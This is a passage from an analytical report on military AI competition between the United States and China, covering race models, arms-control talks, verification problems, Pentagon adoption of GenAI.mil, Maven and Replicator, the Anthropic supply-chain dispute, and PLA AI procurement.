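Nobody can work out these payoffs from a budget, and they surely differ between uses, though the claim that states are locked into racing assumes that every use is the same game. A rival's office chatbot does little harm to other states, so it hardly affects what they choose to do. Untested targeting software may resemble a stag hunt, because a system that picks the wrong targets also hurts the army that owns it. A drone that keeps working through jamming is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, at least for two armies already at war, since each wants it whether or not the other has it.

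### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much safety a competitor would give up, which the two-state game does not show. In the model, development teams, which could be companies or states, race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world.

Each team has a level of skill, *x*, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is *x* − *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of precaution, so full precautions remove the risk. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

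If every team knows how skilled the others are, and the best team leads the next by Δ, the leader chooses a precaution level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The level is capped at 1, which means full precautions. If the leader took more care than this, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes only a fifth of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers that to 60 percent. If the two teams are equally skilled, disaster is almost certain.

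The model's most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their skill can vary by up to four times the amount that full precautions would set a team back. If neither team knows even its own skill, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own skill, the equations give a risk of about 8 percent, and if each knows both teams' skill, about 23 percent. A team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much safety it has to cut to get ahead, while a team that knows nothing has little reason to think that a small cut would decide the race.

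More knowledge does not always raise the danger. If skill varies only as much as full precautions slow a team down, and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from about 56 to 42 percent when teams that knew only their own skill also learn their rival's. The teams learn only about skill. They never see each other's precautions and cannot make agreements about them, so the model gives no reason to oppose inspections. It bears more directly on the White House's wish for regular assessments of how far rivals have adopted AI, because the danger in the model is greatest when the two sides find they are level.

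Military AI differs from the model in two ways. Armed forces are adopting many systems over many years, so there may be no single winner. And when an ordinary weapon fails, it mainly harms the troops and civilians near it, so its owner has a stronger reason to be careful than a team in the model that expects to lose everything if its rival wins.

### Battlefield speed and cuts to testing

Scharre rejects the arms race label but still thinks competition could leave every state worse off, for example through an "arms race in speed". He thinks people and machines deciding together currently make the best decisions, but machines alone are faster. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that decided faster, "even if they're bad".

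Scharre fears that a war fought this way would escalate faster than political leaders intended and be harder to stop, because their forces would act faster than the leaders could decide. He compares the danger to that in financial markets, where trading programs have contributed to "flash crashes", or sudden collapses in price. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no authority can halt fighting between two armies in the same way.

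The comparison is plausible, but it is not evidence that such a war is likely. Speed also matters more for some decisions than for others. A ship has seconds to shoot down a missile, and navies automated that defence long ago, but a commander choosing which bridge to destroy next week gains nothing from deciding in a millisecond.

Competition could also lead militaries to cut testing. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downdraught and loses lift, but carried out 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 a V-22 crashed because of this effect, killing 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 people in all, and the Pentagon continued the programme.

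The V-22 shows that a military will skip tests under pressure, and that people can die as a result. But the programme's manager said that "meeting a funding deadline" had mattered more than finishing the tests, so the pressure did not come from a foreign rival. That makes the V-22 weaker evidence about races between states, but it is still somewhat worrying because deadlines are common in peacetime too. Hegseth's January strategy sets many deadlines, and its waivers extend to testing rules.

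Slow bureaucracy offers little protection against rushed production. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Scharre also points out that militaries accept accidents as part of the job. Accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020.

Commanders want weapons that work and obey them, which gives states a reason not to trade safety for speed. But AI makes it harder to know whether a weapon will work and obey. In 2019 RAND, a research organisation, found that the Pentagon's methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety. An official who cuts tests on a machine-learning system may not know how much risk that adds, so a state can give up more safety than it meant to.

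### Does talk of a race create one?

In the stag hunt, a state that comes to believe its rival will race should race too, so talk of a race could start one. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), make this argument about AI in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that each government sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, which seems to confirm that the race was already real. They conclude that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma.

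They also think the metaphor is useful to people who oppose regulation. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI by arguing that the United States should beat China through innovation and not burden its developers with European-style rules. Lobbyists used the same argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He says it persists because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

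Abiri asks whether giving up rules on AI would help a country win the race, not whether the race is real. It would help only if a lead lasts, rules seriously slow innovation, and moving fast without them makes the country safer. He rejects all three claims. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure describes civilian models, so it is weak evidence of whether an army could keep a lead in drones or targeting.

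The race argument does not always work, either. The House of Representatives passed the ban on state laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Most of this dispute is also about rules for companies. Arbel and Tokson quote the closest military equivalent, Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

People who think the race is real reply that governments respond to what their rivals can do and seem to want, whatever anyone calls it. Talk of a race was not what led Russia and Ukraine to start building drones that resist jamming. Kania's research on the PLA also found that Chinese strategists studied American military programmes closely, so American restraint in speech alone would not have reassured them. Jervis had described this disagreement in the 1970s. When both states mainly want to be safe, reassurance helps and threats and build-ups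 make matters worse, but reassurance encourages a state that wants to expand. The American case for racing assumes that China wants to expand, particularly towards Taiwan, and anyone who accepts that will find the argument about metaphors irrelevant.

The self-fulfilling argument has some historical support. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about them. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built a large force of its own. But the two countries were already rivals and both had other reasons to want missiles, so the mistaken belief was not the only cause of the buildup.

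There is little direct evidence that talk of a race has changed spending on military AI, and China's announced defence spending kept to its steady pace as American talk of a race increased. Such talk probably affects how carefully states adopt AI more than whether they adopt it, because a minister can quickly waive a test, while building a drone industry takes more than rhetoric. Scharre similarly expects states to compete, but advises them to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" that might encourage others to take shortcuts.

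### What rivals have agreed

Rival states are not completely locked into racing. They have agreed to a few limits, most easily where they had to give up little.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. It is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. But neither president had an obvious reason to let software launch a nuclear weapon, so each could trust the other to keep the commitment out of self-interest.

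Broader principles for military AI have lost support. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the closing document and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 non-binding principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but were afraid of restricting themselves more than their adversaries.

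His explanation doesn't fit the American change of mind very well. The United States and China were already rivals in 2023, and a non-binding list of principles doesn't restrict an army any more in 2026 than it did then. But the government in Washington had changed, which suggests that the refusal was partly a political choice.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons aim for a stronger agreement. They have been held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 1995 its members did agree to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined that ban.

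In November 2026 the members met in Geneva to decide what should follow. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate them, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. Russia had blocked the agenda on the opening day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". An expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*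 (2026).

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended with minimal consensus (Ziegler, 2026). The states that want a treaty could write one outside those talks, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out three of the countries that most need restraining.

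### The Trump–Xi understanding

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. China's foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November, but by early December no one had publicly reported that it had taken place.

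Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced their understanding on military AI. Lawder and Chiacu quote him as saying first that it meant humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

These descriptions would have very different effects. If a human has to take part in every military decision that AI makes, a drone could not select its own target after losing its radio link. If a human only has to be involved in launching a major operation, thousands of drones could do so once a general had ordered the attack. The narrower promise would change very little, because no government is known to want its software to start a war unprompted. Even the broader promise doesn't define involvement, so an officer who approves a hundred proposed targets in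 ten minutes would formally be involved in each decision.

China had not publicly confirmed Bessent's account by early December, and neither government had published an agreed text. The closest thing to either is the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in which Xi says the two countries should cooperate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it does not mention weapons or military decisions, and it presents the point as Xi's call rather than an agreement between the two leaders. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

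### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Even with a published text, states would still need a way to check compliance. Nuclear arms treaties relied on counting large objects. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, and under the New START treaty American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to count warheads. A limit on autonomy is harder to check because it concerns what a machine does without a person, and two drones that look identical can run different software. Even if an inspector confirms that a drone requires human approval before attacking, its owner can install another version of the software overnight.

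Inspecting the software would not solve this. A state that showed its code and model weights to a rival would also show the rival how to deceive or jam its weapons. The weights are millions or billions of numbers, and inspectors could not tell by reading them whether a human must approve each strike. They would have to test how the model behaves, and they could not test every situation a war might produce. A military could record each human approval, but it would hold those records itself, and few armies would hand over a log of their targets during a war.

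In the two-state game, this means cheating can go unnoticed for years, and restraint is hardest to keep up when cheating is hard to detect. States can still agree to limits on conduct that the other side can observe, such as how close an unmanned vessel may come to a crewed ship, since a captain can measure the distance without knowing whether a person or a machine is steering. The American and Chinese militaries already have rules of this kind for encounters between their ships and aircraft. The two militaries met in Shanghai to review those rules in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Chinese navy's statement on the talks, as given in Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), does not mention AI.

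## How fast is the United States military adopting AI?

The American military gave its staff access to AI chatbots within months, but its main programme for autonomous drones was supposed to deliver thousands in two years and delivered hundreds. The pace of adoption depends on the kind of AI, and estimates of it vary with what people accept as evidence.

### From announcements to changed operations

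Announcements are the weakest evidence of adoption. In January 2026 a Department of War press release listed xAI's Grok among the models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok was added on 31 August, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Suppliers also exaggerate how widely the site is used. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), dated 9 February, says it is "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", when the Pentagon counted just over a million users.

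A contract is better evidence because somebody has committed money, though its ceiling is only the most the government may spend. User accounts show that people can reach the software and perhaps that they tried it once, so regular use is stronger evidence. The strongest evidence is a change in operations, such as a headquarters doing the same work with fewer people, especially if whoever measured the change neither built nor bought the software.

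### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with only Google's models. Within two months the site had more than a million users, and five of the six military branches had made it their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. By early July it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), more than half of the Pentagon's workforce of three million.

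These totals include people who used the site only once. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who said in September that about half a million people seemed to be using generative AI "pretty much every day to do their jobs". That is 29 percent of the site's users and one in six of the department's staff. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* had described all 1.5 million users in June as daily users, three times Mazol's later figure.

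The number of prompts also suggests that most users use the site lightly. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by May, or about 44 each. That is roughly two a week over the five and a half months since the launch. The true weekly average was higher because many users joined late, but a minority of enthusiasts probably sent a large share of the prompts.

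Mazol's total in September was still 1.7 million, suggesting that growth had stopped over the summer. In another report that week, a senior official claimed more than two million users in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The figures conflict if they count the same thing. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, from before ChatGPT arrived.

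Most of the work is ordinary. Staff use AI to write job descriptions and reports to Congress, and officials have boasted about the reports, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Using AI for these reports is risky because chatbots sometimes invent details and Congress relies on the reports to oversee the department. By April staff had also built about 100,000 AI agents on the site, though that figure doesn't show how many people still use the ones they built.

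*All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a task force that is trying to change how the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps work. That effort could eventually produce evidence of changed operations, which counts of users and prompts can't provide because they don't measure whether anyone saved time.

The Pentagon also missed Hegseth's 30-day limit for one of its largest suppliers, because ChatGPT arrived late. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would be offered on GenAI.mil, and in June it promised a debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT became available there almost seven months after the announcement, following "months of security testing" (Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).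 Hegseth's 30 days run from a model's public release, so any model that OpenAI released between February and July missed the limit on GenAI.mil.

Hegseth also wanted a first demonstration from each of his seven pace-setting projects by July. One of them, GenAI.mil, had more than a million users within a month of his order. The 100,000 agents suggest progress on another, Enterprise Agents. Much less is public about the projects closest to combat, such as Swarm Forge and Agent Network. The Pentagon might well classify a successful demonstration, so outsiders can't tell whether those projects met the deadline.

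### The Maven Smart System

Far fewer people use Maven, but it has changed more of their work. The Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir, puts Project Maven's labels on a map alongside other intelligence and lets officers act on them.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how the US military uses the system to find and strike targets. Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target in the pictures, and a person checks the label. The software then suggests aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target, and an officer compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer picks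 one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Language models, which came later, let officers ask questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Pentagon now also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

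Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*; CSIS). Mazol linked the latest doubling to the war with Iran. In March, the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own established place in the budget, by the end of September. That is a stronger commitment than a pilot contract, which the department can let lapse. The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven from 1 October (Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

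The best measurement of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The Iraq cell is reputed to be the most efficient in American history. But it operated in a real war with 2003 computers, and any decent modern software would have produced some of the reduction in staff.

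Claims about speed are larger and less certain. An official at the agency that analyses American satellite imagery said that image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, had raised it to 5,000. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) repeats these figures and adds that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day. If the official's numbers are even roughly right, the pace of an air campaign is no longer limited by how fast staff can find targets, but by something else, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting.

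Maven is also only one part of the network the Pentagon wants, which would link sensors and commanders across all the services and allied forces. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the department still lacked a framework to guide that effort and was not tracking progress towards specific goals. The services were duplicating each other's work and had limited awareness of what their own experiments had taught them, and adding Maven users does not fix these problems.

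### The dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026, Maven's language features depended on a single company, Anthropic. Palantir and Anthropic had agreed in November 2024 to put Claude on classified networks, where no other leading model was available. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's uses include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It also notes reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

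The Pentagon originally accepted Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but demanded their removal when the two sides renegotiated their contract. Anthropic refused, and at the end of February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges defence contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Trump gave all federal agencies six months to stop using Claude.

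The government found this hard to carry out. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said "We were single-threaded on one vendor" and explained that connecting another model to classified systems takes a lot of work. The Air Force suspended its July removal order to contractors within a month. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was still using Anthropic's Mythos for cyber defence in August, even though the Pentagon officially treated the company as a danger to its security.

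Anthropic sued, and each side has won one ruling. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

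The government has some reason to worry about a company that can alter or restrict a model in the middle of a war, since no voter gave that company influence over military operations. But any company that replaces Anthropic will have the same ability, so blacklisting one supplier does not remove the risk. The Pentagon responded more practically by signing agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, to use their models on classified networks. Several suppliers are safer than one, although opposition from employees may disrupt all of them. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Steckler notes that employees resigned from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind after the companies signed Pentagon contracts without the limits Anthropic had wanted.

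### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were meant to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The programme covered aerial, surface and underwater drones, and later added defences against enemy drones.

By Replicator's deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) quotes a former head of the programme's first phase as saying there were "thousands more on contract". So Replicator may have met its target in contracts, but its deliveries fell far short. Most of the delivered drones were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, according to Steckler. Many of Ukraine's attack drones cost less than $1,000.

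The Pentagon did not publish exact numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that members of Congress complained that they struggled to get information. In July 2024, the department's inspector general announced an investigation that covered whether the chosen systems would work in bad weather and over Pacific distances. The investigation was still under way in January 2026.

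Some of the systems did not work well. In the summer of 2025 two autonomous boats collided in a test off California after a software failure (Responsible Statecraft). A Reuters report carried by Dawn treated such failures as a sign of how hard it is for the Navy to develop boats that move in swarms without human command. Ukraine has done great damage with simpler boats, the report said. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by WJBC, described unreliable hardware, manufacturing delays and trouble getting drones from different companies to work together. People familiar with the programme also told the Journal that three of the dozen or so systems were unfinished or only concepts when officials selected them.

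In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and moved its work into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes the programme's troubles by then to stalled progress, unsteady funding and the lack of a permanent home. *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), by Hicks and her former speechwriter Sherman, argues instead that the core of Replicator has survived, and quotes the American commander in the Pacific, who said of it in December 2025, "It's alive." Its approach and funding have outlasted a change of government, which is unusual. But Replicator was meant to put thousands of drones in soldiers' hands, and a surviving budget is much weaker evidence of success than delivering those drones would be.

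### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as an example to explain why the military adopts AI slowly. In his study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, he finds eight bottlenecks: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight.

The technical problem is that most small drones are limited by their pilots' skill. The best object-recognition models perform about 30 percent worse on the small chips a drone can carry than in the laboratory. Enemies will also try to fool them. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

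Steckler saw the cultural problem himself. He thinks the military resists new methods at first, then sticks to them even when they fail. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. It soon became clear that the pairing did not help, and some units stopped taking their Shadows to war. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the idea.

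Replicator is his example of bureaucracy. Hicks wanted to move quickly without creating a new organisation, so she did not seek a separate budget line for it. The money therefore came through the services, which insisted on their usual contracts, and two offices managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. The military is slow to buy other weapons too. In its 2025 review of weapons programmes, the GAO found that major ones took almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first capability.

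Politics can keep old systems in service. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk drone and spend the money on one better suited to jamming, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it. Manufacturing also limits adoption, because American factories make few drones and the military restricts Chinese parts. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive". One exception is SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, which won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later.

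Testing an unmanned aircraft can take longer than building it. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew a year after the contract award, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until six years later. Accidents grounded the fleet in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

Integration means fitting a new machine into the way a unit fights. The Shadow drone could not keep up with the helicopters it was supposed to help because it took too long to launch and coped badly with wind and rain. Units received Replicator's drones without any new doctrine on how to use them. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, but the US Army's new course lasts three weeks.

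The last bottleneck is human oversight. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The rules had changed more than the technology, so commanders can speed up or slow down approval by changing the rules.

Steckler expects a war with a major power to quickly remove political and bureaucratic obstacles, but not the shortages of parts and factories. Office software largely avoids those shortages, which helps explain why GenAI.mil spread in months and the Replicator drone program did not. GenAI.mil is a website, so it also doesn't need the launch catapults, spare batteries or three-month pilot courses that drones can require.

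### Is process the obstacle, or a safeguard?

People who want faster adoption often blame the Pentagon's procedures. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances. Hicks and Sherman describe several "valleys of death", or points where a promising technology is abandoned because nobody is responsible for funding the next stage. They cite the success of the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon kept the requirements to a minimum and tested the trucks while factories were already producing them, and casualties were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. As Hicks and Sherman acknowledge, the trucks used proven technology and had an almost unlimited budget, but autonomous drones have neither.

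Steckler agrees that the Pentagon buys too slowly, but he wants to keep and modernise its testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and the budget by 80 percent. Two former directors of testing warned that this could leave troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The Switchblade drone, for example, had already underperformed in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for Russian jamming. In a 2025 internal memo, the Army described one of its new communications systems as "very high risk" and wrote, "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure".

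Replicator supports both sides of this argument, because it bought drones slowly and tested them carelessly. Dividing responsibility for a drone between two offices delays it without showing whether it works. Testing the drone under heavy jamming also takes time, but it can reveal a fault before soldiers depend on it. The Pentagon could therefore simplify its contracts without weakening its tests, but Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes both contracting and testing requirements, and the same board can waive either.

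Tests can also be quick when a failure would do little harm. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. This approach works for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but it is a poor way to find faults in a large autonomous weapon operating near friendly troops.

Cutting tests may not speed up adoption. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of one warship put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using the system in combat. The Navy had already bought the software and delivered it to the ship.

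## How far has China's military got with AI?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is trying out AI in nearly every part of its work, but outsiders know little about how much ordinary units use it. Public records of the American military's use of AI include user counts, such as 1.7 million for GenAI.mil, as well as audits and complaints from Congress. China publishes no comparable counts, and its auditors don't report publicly on failing programmes. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judged that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because there is too little reliable information.

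### How outsiders study the PLA

Official texts are the easiest evidence to find, but they mostly set out aims. In July 2026 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that the armed forces should make more use of unmanned, intelligent technology and "gradually establish an intelligent military system", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). The word "gradually" implies that the system did not yet exist, nearly nine years after Xi first urged the PLA to speed up this work.

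Purchasing records are more specific. PLA units publish requests to attract bids from companies they have not worked with before, and notices when they award contracts. The requests are evidence of what a unit wanted, and the notices are evidence that it found a supplier. These records don't show whether the product worked or is still in use, and they leave out secret purchases.

Patents and research papers are weak evidence that the PLA has a system in service, because a university can patent a drone controller that no army buys. Video proves only that a machine exists and ran when the PLA filmed it. Flights near other countries are better evidence, because those countries can record them independently.

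### What the PLA asked for

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that published *Harnessed Lightning*, have studied both the PLA's purchase requests and its contract awards. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers the requests. The team searched public PLA purchasing documents from 2023 and 2024 for AI-related keywords, then had a language model judge whether each document concerned AI, which left more than 9,000 requests. The model translated these into English, and the researchers read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies.

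The total of 9,000 is a loose count because the researchers included requests for anything that might support AI, such as data collection. They did not count requests by task because many were too vague to classify. They also withheld references to individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check how they interpreted them.

Many of the requests concerned the sea. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, help torpedoes home in on targets and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. It also wanted data on ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which software needs to distinguish a submarine from the background sound of the sea. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan.

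Other requests were for tracking satellites. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA wants to use AI to counter American strengths, and the submarine requests support that conclusion well. The evidence on space is weaker, as they acknowledge. The Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor detects, and some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital calculations.

The PLA also wanted decision-support software similar to Maven. Its requests included a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and software to predict how certain kinds of world events would develop. The researchers think the PLA wants such help partly because it does not trust the judgement of its own officers. They also warn that if Chinese leaders rely on software to interpret foreign events, American attempts to signal restraint in a crisis may no longer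 work as intended.

Some requests had little to do with fighting. One was for a system to make deepfakes, which are false but realistic videos or recordings, from public material in at least ten languages, and another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. A base-security request listed more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. One unit wanted to screen the social media accounts of thousands of people, possibly its own staff, for signs of online gambling and other risky behaviour.

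Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines only three to six months after signing. None was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues see this as prototyping, in which the PLA buys many cheap trials, expects some to fail and learns which ideas are worth pursuing. That is plausible, but outsiders would also see mostly small requests if the PLA kept its large AI projects secret.

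Many requests also excluded companies less than three years old, even though the military was looking for new ideas. But some units asked for models from DeepSeek, an AI company founded in 2023. Some also sought American-designed chips. The researchers concluded that the PLA was experimenting widely, but they could not tell how much it had successfully adopted.

### Who supplies the PLA

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of moving civilian technology into the armed forces. It grew out of a policy that worked mainly in the other direction. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms manufacturers to make civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of his defence policy. One of its aims is to let more companies compete with the state conglomerates that have long dominated military contracts.

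*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 to examine who now wins AI work. The 2,090 awards with a published price totalled $535.5 million, averaging about $256,000 each. The total is far less than *Harnessed Lightning* estimated for 2020 alone, so most of the spending is probably missing from these records.

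The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. This table's number of contracts for state firms is an estimate based on those firms' average contract value and the share of their contracts without a price.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
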